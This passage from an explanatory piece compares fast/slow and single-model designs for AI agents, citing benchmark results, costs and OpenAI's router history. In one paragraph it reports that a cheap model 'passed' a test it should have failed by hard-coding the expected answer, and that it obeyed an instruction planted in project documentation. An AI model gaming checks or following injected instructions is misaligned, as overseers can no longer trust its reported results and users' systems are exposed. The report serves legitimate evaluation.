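With plenty of time, the slow model alone does as well as AgileThinker, which pairs it with a fast model. As time runs short, the slow model's score drops sharply, while AgileThinker's falls much more slowly. The fast model alone has a similar problem as games get harder. At 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

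Wen and colleagues describe AgileThinker's advantage as consistent, but their full results include exceptions. In Snake at 4,000 tokens per step, the fast model alone scored 0.48 and AgileThinker scored 0.42. With the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 at the same speed, the fast mode alone averaged 0.42 across the three hard games and AgileThinker averaged 0.39. Very short fragments of reasoning about an old position may hurt the reactive thread's play more than they help it.

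The reactive thread also needs enough time to finish. At 8,000 tokens per step, its best share was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games. If it gets far less, it runs out of tokens before it can use the planning thread's reasoning.

Wen and colleagues also ran the games in wall-clock time on DeepSeek's own service, which produced about 21 tokens per second. AgileThinker won all three games, but the games moved only once every six minutes. At that token speed, the tightest setting in the table allows about three minutes per move. The result would carry over to a one-second step only on hardware that could generate thousands of tokens per second.

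The design is also harder to use with commercial models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't give developers their models' raw reasoning. Wen and colleagues tried a reduced version with Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which the fast thread saw only the slow thread's finished answer. In Freeway at 4,000 tokens per step, the reduced version scored 0.26, compared with 0.05 for the slow thread alone. At 16,000 tokens, both scored 0.70.

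### Drafting ahead and checking

Speculative execution also runs the slow model continuously, but uses it as a checker. In the usual form, a small model drafts the next action and the agent carries it out immediately while a large model reasons about the same step. If the large model arrives at the same action, the agent already has the result. If not, the agent discards that result and carries out the large model's choice.

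Drafting the next action with a fast model saves less time than it might seem. Suppose the large model reasons for 20 seconds and the action, a web search, takes another 5, for a total of 25 seconds. If the draft is correct, the search can run while the large model reasons, but the agent still waits 20 seconds for the large model. Even perfect drafts would therefore save only a fifth of the time.

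Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DualSpec*, shortened the check for research agents, which alternate between searching the web and visiting pages. At each step:

1. A small model reasons and drafts an action. At the same time, the large model proposes a page to visit without reasoning.
2. If the small model has drafted a search, the agent uses that draft. If it has drafted a visit, the agent normally uses the large model's proposal. It keeps the small model's draft when the reasoning behind it is long, since that reasoning may help later steps.
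3. The large model answers yes or no to whether the agent is making progress. The score is log p(yes) − log p(no), so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 2.2.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the agent carries out the draft. Otherwise, the large model reasons in full and chooses the action itself.

If drafting takes 3 seconds and checking takes 1 in the example above, an accepted step takes 9 seconds, including the search. If one step in five is rejected and also needs 20 seconds of reasoning, the average is 13 seconds per step, a little over half the original time.

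The two kinds of draft come from an experiment on 103 text-only questions from GAIA, a research benchmark. The large model, reasoning at every step, answered 63.1 per cent correctly. Accuracy stayed the same when the small reasoning model wrote the searches, but fell to 57.3 per cent when the large model wrote them without reasoning. The order reversed for page visits, where the large model without reasoning scored 64.1 per cent and the small model with reasoning scored 56.3 per cent. A search can be worded in many ways, but a list of results offers only a few pages to choose from. Each question is worth about one percentage point, so the gap between the two kinds of draft is six questions for searches and eight for page visits.

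The full system was 1.33 to 3.28 times as fast as the large model alone, and about twice as fast on average. With models of 72 billion and 8 billion parameters, it matched the large model's score of 63.1 per cent on GAIA in 42 per cent less time. The large model needed to reason in full on only 20 to 30 per cent of steps to reach about its usual accuracy.

DualSpec is therefore partly an argument for a gate that controls when the large model reasons at length. The large model evaluates every step but reasons at length on only a few. It decides which ones itself, so the system doesn't depend on the small model's confidence. Speculation in its usual form also requires actions whose results the agent can discard, such as searching and reading. A refund agent could look up the payment log before the slow model requests it, but it couldn't speculatively send a $60 refund.

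### Paying for thought that changes nothing

The main objection to running a slow model all the time is that most of its work makes no difference. Suppose the online shop's refund agent kept its slow model running while a customer took two hours to reply. At 30 seconds per answer, the model would produce 240 answers. If each cost 0.6 cents, as GPT-5.2 calls did in the ReDAct test, the shop would pay $1.44 for answers produced while nothing happened in the case.

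Robot makers reply that they have already paid for the hardware. Each of Figure's robots carries two low-power processors, one for the slow model and one for the fast policy, so switching the slow model off between events would save only electricity. Delay matters more, because a dropped glass costs more than either the electricity or the processor. Companies that run voice agents often rent their computing, so running the slow model all the time does add to their bill. Delay still matters more, because a caller notices a silence of a few seconds but doesn't see what the computing cost.

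Wen and colleagues answered part of the objection by making AgileThinker's threads take turns on one stream of tokens instead of running on separate ones. The average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.72, compared with 0.39 for the fast model alone, so most of the benefit came from dividing the work and not from using more compute. The pair still uses more tokens, because the fast model alone stops as soon as it has an answer and AgileThinker's planning thread does not.

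A gate would be better than running the slow model all the time if it matched the always-on agent's score, with the same two models and the same clock, while using far fewer slow-model tokens. It should also beat an agent that starts the slow model equally often at random. Wen and colleagues compared AgileThinker with each model alone, and Zhang and colleagues compared DPT-Agent with other ways of using a language model, so neither experiment settles the question. AgileThinker's results suggest that a gate could win on easy games, where the fast model alone did as well as the pair. A gate that never started the slow model on those games would have saved all the planning tokens. On hard games, it would have had to run the slow model much of the time.

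Quick triggers would also help the gate, particularly with a slow model that takes many seconds, since a trigger then has several seconds to fire. Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, notes that agents in real-time settings usually run the slow model continuously, while turn-based agents usually gate it. Bailo tested a gate in the video game Doom, which kept running while the slow model reasoned, but compared different triggers and did not test the gate against a slow model that runs continuously.

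## The case for one model throughout

Some designers use one model for every decision because context can get lost in the handover between a fast policy and a slow model. Some let the model vary how much it reasons from step to step, while others use the strongest model available even for easy steps.

### Teaching a model when to think

A language model can act at once or write out its reasoning first, so in principle it could choose between the two at each step. Teaching it to choose well is hard because the usual training method, reinforcement learning, strengthens whatever the model did in attempts that succeeded. A household task may take 20 steps and end in a single success or failure, which doesn't show which steps needed long reasoning. In *Think Fast and Slow*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way ended up reasoning at length on most steps, because long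 reasoning tended to coincide with success.

Their alternative, CogRouter, gives the model four levels of thinking:

- Level 1: act without any written reasoning.
- Level 2: describe the current situation and the available actions, then act.
- Level 3: also restate the goal and review what earlier actions achieved.
- Level 4: compare several possible actions by imagining their consequences.

At every step the model writes the number of a reasoning level, then reasoning at that level, then an action. The gate is therefore inside the model, and opening it takes a few tokens.

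Yang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, in two stages. In the supervised stage, GPT-4o supplied successful solutions to practice tasks. For each step, the researchers picked a level at random and had GPT-4o write reasoning at that level leading to the action it had already taken. The small model then learned to reproduce the result. This teaches a model how to think at each level but not when to use each one. The random choice was meant to avoid passing on GPT-4o's preferences. When GPT-4o chose the levels, the small model used level 3 on 92 per cent of steps in ALFWorld's household tasks, even after the second stage.

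The second stage uses reinforcement learning, with credit for each step:

1. The model attempts each task eight times. An attempt scores 1 if it succeeds in the required format and 0 otherwise.
2. Each attempt gets an advantage, its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the eight succeed, the successes get +1 and the failures −1.
3. For every step of a successful attempt, the model writes fresh reasoning at all four levels, while the action stays the same.
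4. The training program measures how confident each piece of reasoning makes the model in that action, as the average log-probability of the action's tokens.
5. It rescales the four confidences to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives z₁ to z₄. Level k then receives this share of the advantage:

share_k = exp(2z_k) / (exp(2z₁) + … + exp(2z₄))

6. In a failed attempt, every step receives the same penalty.

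Suppose the agent has just opened the bathroom door and its next action is to go in. If the average log-probabilities at levels 1 to 4 are −0.05, −0.10, −0.15 and −0.30, the levels receive about 68, 23, 8 and less than 1 per cent of the credit, so the model learns to take such steps without thinking.

The reward includes no penalty for length, so the model saves tokens only where short reasoning leaves it at least as confident as long reasoning. The rescaling in step 5 also discards the size of the differences. If the gaps in the example were ten times smaller, the shares would not change, so a trivial difference in confidence can strongly favour one level.

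Step 6 matters too. In a variant that also weighted failed attempts by confidence, confident mistakes were penalised most heavily. The model avoided these penalties by using level 1, where it was less confident, on 83 per cent of steps, and its success rate on ALFWorld fell from 92.5 to 83.0 per cent.

### What CogRouter achieved

Each score below comes from 200 test tasks in ALFWorld and 200 in ScienceWorld, the simulated science lessons that SwiftSage ran on. All rows except the last use Qwen2.5-7B.

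| | ALFWorld success | ScienceWorld success | Output tokens per task, average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 50.5% | 2.5% | 1,156 |
| Supervised training on solutions | 62.5% | 19.0% | 578 |
| AdaptThink (learns to think or not think) | 81.5% | 44.5% | 1,343 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 83.5% | 53.0% | 4,367 |
| CogRouter | 92.5% | 72.0% | 1,641 |
| OpenAI's o3, without training on the tasks | 74.0% | 54.0% | 4,738 |

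The comparison with o3 is the least informative because the small models practised on about 4,500 simulations from the same two environments, while o3, a 2025 model, practised on none. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is fairer because both models started from the same supervised stage. In that comparison, CogRouter solved more tasks with 62 per cent fewer tokens.

Choosing a depth for each step seems to help. On ALFWorld, ordinary training produced a model that used level 4 on 77 per cent of steps and solved 83.5 per cent of tasks. Another variant, which measured confidence by the action's least likely token, used level 1 on 93 per cent of steps and solved 81.5 per cent. CogRouter used level 1 on 55 per cent of steps, spread the rest over the other three levels, and beat both success rates by at least nine percentage points. But Yang and colleagues did not run the equivalent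 of a random-escalation baseline, in which the trained model uses the same mix of levels at random steps.

The model's choices followed a sensible pattern. On ScienceWorld, it used level 4 for 22 per cent of decisions at the start of a task and 7 per cent later, while level 1 rose from 49 to 95 per cent by the end. It also used level 4 more on long tasks than on short ones, 22 per cent against 8. (The paper gives the same percentages for short tasks as for all ScienceWorld tasks together, so one set is probably a mistake.)

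The token counts cover only what the models wrote. CogRouter on Qwen used about 2,000 tokens per solved task, compared with 1,400 for the model with supervised training alone, though CogRouter solved twice as many tasks. On Llama, CogRouter used 1,100 tokens per solved task and the model with supervised training alone used 2,000. An agent also has to read the record of the task at each step, and thinking less does not shorten that record, because CogRouter keeps only observations and actions in it.

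### Thinking as a setting

Anthropic introduced this idea to commercial models in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it described as a hybrid reasoning model. The model could answer immediately or reason first, and developers could cap its reasoning tokens. Anthropic argued that reasoning should be an ability of one model rather than a separate product, just as people use one brain for quick replies and careful reflection. With Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it let the model decide when to reason, within an effort level that the developer sets.

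OpenAI made the same move in ChatGPT in August 2026, for a reason closer to the handover problem. According to *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026), users who ask for more effort should notice the model taking longer, not a switch to a different model with its own tone and style.

Lower effort reduces how much a model writes, but the model still has to read its input. Astra, the strongest model in OpenAI's GPT-6 family, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. Suppose an agent's record has grown to 50,000 tokens and its next action takes 50 tokens to write. Reading the record costs 50 cents, and writing the action costs a quarter of a cent. Reasoning for 2,000 tokens adds 10 cents, so skipping it saves only about a sixth of the cost of the step. Skipping it saves a much larger share when the provider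 has cached the record from the previous step, because Astra reads cached tokens at a tenth of the price. An agent loses this discount when it switches models.

### OpenAI's router

OpenAI has tried both arrangements in ChatGPT. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models, and a router chose between them for each message. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, lists a main model and a thinking model, a smaller version of each, and a "pro" version of the thinking model. OpenAI's announcement said the router considered the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the router as a fix for the previous menu of models, which he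 called a "very confusing mess".

Many users resented losing control over which model answered, and some suspected OpenAI of sending them to cheaper models. Others missed GPT-4o, the older model they had come to treat as a friend or therapist. Altman acknowledged that the switch had broken for part of launch day, making GPT-5 look less capable than it was. Anand Chowdhary, cofounder of the sales-software company FirstQuadrant, told Goldman, "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken."

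Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, suspected that the router was sending parts of one question to different models, so that their answers contradicted each other, but could not confirm it.

Within days, OpenAI repaired the router, raised usage limits and brought GPT-4o back. VentureBeat reported that all paying users had GPT-4o as a default option again, along with access to other older models.

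In December 2025, OpenAI withdrew automatic routing from free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, who then got the quick GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose a reasoning model. OpenAI's stated reason was "to maximise choice", according to a release note reproduced in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) gives a more commercial explanation. In four months, the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent, but it had hurt daily user numbers because people preferred fast answers to better ones. Reasoning models are expensive to run, so the router had raised OpenAI's costs for these users as well as their waiting times. Users on the Plus and Pro plans kept the router.

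By August 2026, one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave Plus and Pro users both instant answers and deeper reasoning, with a slider to set how much it reasoned. Free users got the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna and a "Think" button. GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT in October, kept this arrangement. GPT-6 Sol covers four settings from Instant to Extra High, and only the Pro setting uses Astra. OpenAI says that on Plus and Pro, Instant does not switch to a higher setting for a hard question, even if the user types "think harder", so users must choose the higher setting themselves. A help page for plans sold by the seat describes an option that lets ChatGPT add reasoning by itself while Instant is selected, so OpenAI has not abandoned automatic gating.

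GPT-6 also shortens the wait by starting to answer before it finishes reasoning. *GPT-6向所有用户开放，ChatGPT交互升级* (杨, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 at Extra High began to answer about as soon as GPT-5.6 at Medium and scored higher than GPT-5.6 at Extra High.

This history is weak evidence against gates in agents. A chat user notices delays and changes in tone, whereas a refund agent's customer sees only the outcome. OpenAI also never published a comparison of the router's choices with random ones. The history does support a 2025 prediction by Aiden Chaoyang He, cofounder of the AI company TensorOpera, who told Goldman that companies would alternate between routing among specialised models and merging them into one.

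Developers can also get fast and slow behavior from one model by calling it in different ways. For example, OpenAI's Decisions API and its general-purpose Responses API both run GPT-6 Luna. Box compared the two on 30 insurance certificates and found that the Decisions API chose the next step about five times faster with the same accuracy, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*. Thirty cases are too few to detect a small loss of accuracy. Both interfaces charge the same for input, so the gain is mostly in time. An agent could use Luna's probabilities as the fast policy and Luna's written reasoning as the slow model, but the slow model would be the weakest member of the GPT-6 family.

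### The strongest model for everything

Many programmers give every step to the best model they can get. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that he used Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking switched on for all his work. Opus was bigger and slower than Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet, but he found it needed less steering and used tools better, so it almost always finished sooner. Cherny's employer sells both models, and his claim was about time, not money.

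The claim about money depends on what happens after a failure. The sum that sets a gate's threshold also works for whole tasks. If one attempt costs k and succeeds with probability s, and a person's time to notice a failure and finish the job costs H, the expected cost of a completed task is

k + (1 − s)H

Suppose a cheap model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 70 per cent of the time, while a strong one costs $2 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If a failure costs $20, the expected cost per task is $6.10 with the cheap model and $4.00 with the strong one. The strong model is the better buy whenever a failure costs more than $9.50. If a program can detect every failure at no cost and the agent can retry until it succeeds, the expected cost per completed task is instead the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, which is 14 cents for the cheap model and $2.22 for the strong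 one.

In the 2026 ReDAct experiment, GPT-5.2 cost roughly ten times as much per token as the small models. On ALFWorld, however, it cost only about four times as much per successful episode as Qwen3-80B (14.4 cents versus 3.4 cents, with each model used alone). The total bill with Llama 3.3 70B alone was nearly two thirds of the bill with GPT-5.2 alone.

A low price per token therefore overstates the saving, but the cheaper models still cost less per success if failures cost nothing. Qwen failed ten more times per hundred episodes than GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 becomes cheaper once a failure costs more than about 90 cents, which is less than two minutes' pay at $30 an hour. Qwen with a gate was still a better choice than GPT-5.2 alone, because it had the same success rate and cost 5 cents per success.

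### Judgment and labour

Designers who split the work reply that models now differ greatly in price. Astra costs 100 times as much per token as Luna. OpenAI markets its models for different work, and *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes Luna as suited to routine extraction and summarisation, Sol to recurring coding and agent work, and Astra to the hardest jobs. Robert Nishihara, cofounder of the software company Anyscale, told Goldman that keeping models separate also lets a company upgrade one without retraining the rest.

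*How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) argues that most of the cost of running an agent comes from reading input, citing an estimate by the cost-tracking company Vantage that input accounts for about 85 per cent of the cost of a typical agent session. Mane, an engineer who runs agents on three tiers of model, recommends dividing work into judgment (deciding what is correct) and labour (carrying out something already specified) instead of by difficulty. A step counts as judgment if nobody can write the check for it before it runs, and it goes to the strongest model. Everything else goes to the cheapest model that passes its check. In Mane's setup, a 27-billion-parameter model running locally came close to a leading model at applying code changes that Mane had already described.

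The same tests support part of the case for one strong model. Mane set a task the agent should have failed, and in 10 of 13 configurations, all from one family of models, the cheap model "passed" by writing the expected answer into the code. It also followed an instruction planted in a project's documentation in 16 of 20 trials. Even a step that looks mechanical can require judgment, as when an agent has to make one settings file match another but it isn't clear which file has the intended value. The cheap model's work therefore needs a reviewer. If the strong model has to read everything the cheap one read, the saving disappears, so Mane has the reviewer read only the specification and the finished change.

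Even when one model's price is 100 times another's, the difference per decision can be so small that a slight gain in accuracy repays it, as with ReDAct's calls. Suppose the refund agent reads 5,000 tokens and writes 50 for each routine decision. Astra would then cost 5.2 cents more per decision than Luna. If a wrong refund costs the shop $20, Astra is worth the extra money once its error rate is 0.26 percentage points lower than Luna's. If a mistake costs $2, the difference has to be 2.6 points. OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches Astra at a fifth of the price. Using Sol instead would cut the extra cost to about one cent and the required differences to 0.05 and 0.5 points.

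## Which decisions are routine

A gate saves little unless most of an agent's decisions are routine, meaning that the fast policy handles them about as well as the slow model would. The worked example for a gate assumed that 85 decisions in 100 were easy. Roitman's observation that most software decisions are bounded doesn't show that most are routine, because a question with five fixed answers can still be very hard.

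### Single judgments

The largest test so far is *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It has 92,125 questions with fixed options, taken from 268 public sources and covering 105 kinds of decision, such as whether a message is phishing, whether a patch fixes a bug, and whether a customer-service chat should go to a manager. The correct answers come from those sources, which relied on test results, expert labels or later events. The 30 models tested were 10 decision models, 13 language models that anyone can download, and 7 commercial ones.

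On the 87 kinds of decision that involve no agent, Jev was right 72.6 per cent of the time, took 321 milliseconds per request and cost $0.052 per 1,000 requests. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 81.1 per cent of the time, but took 2,293 milliseconds and cost $10.38. GPT-6 Luna, a small language model, was about as accurate as Jev (71.2 per cent) but took about four times as long (1,276 milliseconds).

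Opus costs about 200 times as much as Jev, but it makes 85 fewer errors per 1,000 decisions. Those 1,000 decisions cost an extra $10.33, or about 12 cents per error avoided. A company that can wait two seconds and loses more than 12 cents on a typical error should prefer Opus for this mix of questions, but the better choice changes with the kind of decision.

| Kind of decision | Jev | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gap in points |
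|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and moderation | 86.7% | 86.2% | −0.5 |
| Retrieval and ranking | 77.0% | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| Filtering and grouping large batches | 75.3% | 77.7% | 2.4 |
| Dialogue | 73.2% | 76.5% | 3.3 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 81.9% | 91.6% | 9.7 |
| Code | 65.9% | 82.0% | 16.1 |
| Tables, logs and other structured data | 78.7% | 95.2% | 16.5 |
| Forecasting | 44.1% | 61.6% | 17.5 |

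At the average price, Opus costs about 57 cents per error avoided on retrieval and 6 cents on forecasting. Jev trails by nearly as much on code and structured data as on forecasting, although Chen and colleagues single out knowledge and forecasting as weak points of decision models. The small gaps are mostly on questions a model can answer by reading the material it is given, while the large ones are on questions that also require calculation, outside knowledge or a guess about the future, such as which of three energy prices will rise most over the next 90 days.

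Reasoning helped on these bounded questions, but only when the models could do enough of it. Four downloadable models were all less accurate than Jev when they answered immediately, but three of them became more accurate than Jev when they could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. Cutting the reasoning off after 128 tokens lowered the score of one of them, DiffusionGemma, from 69.7 to 56.3 per cent.

These scores understate the gap between a fast policy and a slow model, because Opus ran at its lowest reasoning effort. They are also weak evidence of how accurate a fast policy would be in a given product, because the research datasets contain some wrong labels and are harder and more varied than one shop's customer messages.

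### From single steps to whole tasks

Chen and colleagues tested agents' sequential decisions in two ways. They had models answer questions about 3,481 steps recorded from other agents and act in 138 closed-loop environments, including web shopping, coding, household tasks, games and driving. At each step, a program described the situation and listed the available actions, and the model picked one. Nine models scored within four points of one another on the recorded steps, but their success rates in the closed loops, averaged over 127 environments, ranged from 5.7 to 32.9 per cent.

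| Model | Accuracy on recorded steps | Step questions left unanswered | Closed-loop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 71.3% | 0.3% | 32.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.1% | 0.1% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.9% | 0.0% | 26.2% |
| DiffusionGemma-26B | 68.2% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.1% | 0.0% | 21.7% |
| Jev | 67.8% | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 67.8% | 13.7% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.8% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
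| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.4% | 0.7% | 18.9% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that errors may build up during a task. If an agent needs 20 correct steps, gets each one right 95 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). With 68 per cent accuracy per step, it would succeed about once in 2,000 attempts. Gemma-4-31B finished a third of its tasks with a step accuracy of 71 per cent, so this calculation must leave something out.

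It leaves out recovery. An agent that opens the wrong cupboard can close it and try another. If e is the chance of an error at each step and f is the share of errors that ruin the task, the chance of finishing n steps is

(1 − e × f)ⁿ

If the agent errs on 5 per cent of steps and one error in five is fatal, it finishes 82 per cent of 20-step tasks. Errors also cluster. If the agent never errs on half of its tasks, because they are easy, and errs on 10 per cent of steps in the other half, its average step accuracy is still 95 per cent, but it finishes 56 per cent of 20-step tasks even if every error is fatal.

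The recorded steps also mostly test something other than choosing actions. Only two of the seven kinds of question ask for the next action or the details of a tool call. The others ask the model to judge someone else's work, for instance whether the task is complete or which step caused a failure. Unanswered questions count as wrong, which lowers the scores of Jev and Vega. They were right on about 78 per cent of the step questions they answered, well above Qwen3.5-9B, so some of their advantage over it in the closed loops is unsurprising. But Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both answered every question, and Qwen3.8-27B succeeded more than four times as often with a step accuracy only one point higher. A designer therefore can't predict from single-step scores which fast policy will finish tasks.

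Jev's results in individual environments show how uneven routine work is. (They average about 26 per cent, not the 17.4 per cent in the table, so they may come from a different run.) Jev completed 91 per cent of 114 tasks in a customer-service test with no live customer, where the agent picks one of 43 tools and fills in the details from lists. It completed 46 per cent of household tasks, 29 per cent of shopping trips and none of its games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting.

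The list of options also matters. On 40 software bugs, Jev fixed 40 per cent when the list of candidate actions included the correct patch, but 12 per cent when another model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the candidates. Writing good options may be the part that needs the slow model.

In 14 environments, the benchmark also runs in real time. Before each new decision takes effect, the previous action continues for the model's typical response time. Jev lost all ten of its games of Pong 21–0, and got a simulated car through a roundabout 70 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues did not run a paused version of these games, so the results don't show whether Jev lost because it responded too late or because it chose badly. They also didn't test Opus or another large commercial model in any of the closed loops, so we don't know how many of the failed tasks would have succeeded with a slow model.

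Which decisions a gate should treat as routine depends partly on whether the agent can recover from mistakes. Suppose that in a 20-step refund case, only three steps can do lasting damage, such as sending money. If the fast policy is right 95 per cent of the time on each of those three, the case ends well 86 per cent of the time. If a slow model that is right 99 per cent of the time handles them instead, that rises to 97 per cent. The fast policy can handle the other 17 steps even if it often gets them wrong, as long as the agent notices its errors.

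### How practice makes a decision routine

The share of decisions that are routine isn't fixed, because practice can make hard decisions easy. In 1977, Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider had people search quickly changing displays for letters they had memorised. When the target letters never appeared as distractors, practice made searching for four letters almost as quick as searching for one. When letters switched between being targets and distractors, the search stayed slow and effortful even after long practice. By the same logic, a refund decision can become routine only if the same facts keep leading to the same action.

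Gordon Logan's 1988 theory explains why practice makes people faster as a race between memory and calculation. A beginner asked which letter comes two places after F counts along the alphabet. Each time they solve the problem, they store another memory of the answer. The next time, counting and retrieval of every stored memory start together, and the first to finish supplies the answer. Suppose counting takes 2 seconds and retrieving a single memory takes 4 seconds on average, with exponentially distributed times. The fastest of N memories then takes 4/N seconds on average. One memory is faster than counting 39 per cent of the time, and the fastest of eight is faster 98 per cent of the time. Logan used a more general family of distributions, which reproduces the usual pattern of large gains early in practice and smaller ones later.

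An agent can't use this race to choose between its fast decision model and a slow reasoning model. A person who has never seen a problem has no answer to retrieve, so counting finishes first. The decision model answers in a third of a second whether or not it has seen anything similar, so it would always finish first.

Soar, an AI program that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, has a clearer signal. Its rules propose actions, and when they don't determine which one to take, Soar reaches an impasse and starts a search. Once the search finds an answer, a process called chunking turns it into a new rule whose conditions are the facts the search used. If the refund agent worked this way, the double-charge case might produce the rule "if a refund failed because the card expired, offer store credit". The rule would leave out the customer's name and the $20 because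 the search didn't use them. The agent could then handle the next case of this kind without an impasse.

Chunking moves work from slow to fast solving only where the search found something general. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues saw a similar shift in SOFAI as it gained experience, but the version whose fast solver moved at random kept depending on the slow one. Soar's developers also found that some learned rules took so long to match against the current situation that they slowed the program down.

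### Storing plans and skills

Designers of language-model agents now store solved problems in several forms. Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Plan Caching*, reuse whole plans:

1. A cheap model reduces each request to a keyword. For example, "compute the average of all numbers listed in an external document" becomes "mean calculation".
2. If the keyword exactly matches a stored one, a small model adapts the stored plan to the new request.
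3. If there is no match, a large model writes a plan from scratch.
4. After a successful run, the system removes names and numbers from the plan and stores the rest as a template.

Across five sets of tasks, this method halved the cost and kept 96.6 per cent of the accuracy that the large planner achieved alone. One set had 100 questions about company finances, with GPT-4o as the large planner and Llama 3.1 8B as the small one.

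| | Requests that reused a plan | Total cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room for only one stored plan | 2% | $3.97 | 92.0% |
| Keywords match exactly | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| Keywords over 80% similar | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| Keywords over 60% similar | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

Reusing plans on an exact match saved $2.11 and led to about 6.5 more wrong answers, or 32 cents saved per extra error. Loosening the match to 60 per cent similarity saved only another 11 cents per extra error. The matching rule therefore determines which requests are treated as routine, and a looser rule includes more that are not. The share of requests that reused a plan rose from 14 per cent after the first fifth of the questions to 48 per cent by the end.

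*AgenticCache* (Kim, Wu and Tambe, 2026) stores something smaller, the step that usually follows another step. In simulated households, GPT-5 followed an instruction to grasp a target with one to put the object in a container 59.7 per cent of the time. The agent keeps a table of such pairs and the situations in which each occurred. It scores each candidate next step by multiplying how often the pair has occurred by how often the language model has confirmed that step. The language model checks the agent's choices in the background and replaces any plan it rejects. In a cooking task with GPT-5, running time fell from 12.9 hours to 1.8, cost fell from $21.00 to $4.40, and the success rate rose from 94 to 100 per cent.

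The table had a usable entry for 39 to 46 per cent of the cooking decisions, at least 66 per cent of those in a puzzle game and at least 73 per cent in household transport. These figures are among the few direct measurements of how repetitive an agent's work is. Usable entries aren't always correct. In a separate check, the agent's plan matched GPT-5's choice about 76 per cent of the time.

A skill library stores written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when they seem relevant. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills that people had selected raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 16.6 percentage points across 18 combinations of model and agent software. Skills that the models wrote for themselves did not help, and in an earlier round of the benchmark they lowered the average by 1.3 points, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills. *How Well Do Agentic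 Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that much of the gain from skills disappears when agents have to pick the right one from a collection of about 34,000. So an agent may have a good routine and still need careful thought to recognise when it applies.

Distillation trains the fast policy on a slow model's answers so that it can make routine decisions itself. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta trained a model to directly give answers it had previously reached through several extra steps. This worked for tasks such as ignoring irrelevant or biased text and comparing two responses, but not for mathematical problems that the model solved by writing out its working. Some decisions may still need slow reasoning however much training the fast policy gets.

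### When a routine goes stale

Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 how a routine can keep people from seeing a better answer. Participants had to measure out a given amount of water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solution is to fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several problems with the same solution, they got jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The old method works, but 23 − 3 is quicker. About 83 per cent used the old method on problems like this, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of people who had skipped the practice problems. They then got jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, where the old method fails and 28 − 3 works. Nearly two thirds of the practised group couldn't solve it, compared with 5 per cent of the others.

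The old routine visibly fails on the last problem, so a gate with a lack-of-progress trigger would catch it. On the others, the routine still produces an acceptable answer, and nothing signals that a better one exists. Suppose the online shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14. A stored plan that pays a refund on day 20 will still run without errors, the payment system will report success, and no trigger will fire.

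Software documentation goes stale in the same way. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) tested whether agents can keep skills up to date, using 105 new releases of 57 software projects. Each release had made part of a skill set wrong, with a median of 92 outdated lines, but the old instructions still loaded normally. Six leading agents were given the old skills and the full list of code changes, and had to fix only what was outdated. They scored from 29.9 to 69.7 per cent on a scale that combines the share of outdated lines they caught with the share of their edits that were needed. Since the researchers selected the releases, the test doesn't show how often an ordinary release breaks a skill.

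Repairing skills can also damage them. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes an agent that had a rule for extracting numbers from documents and revised it after each new case. Each edit was reasonable, but the agent couldn't see which earlier cases the rule already covered, so the rule drifted towards the latest case.

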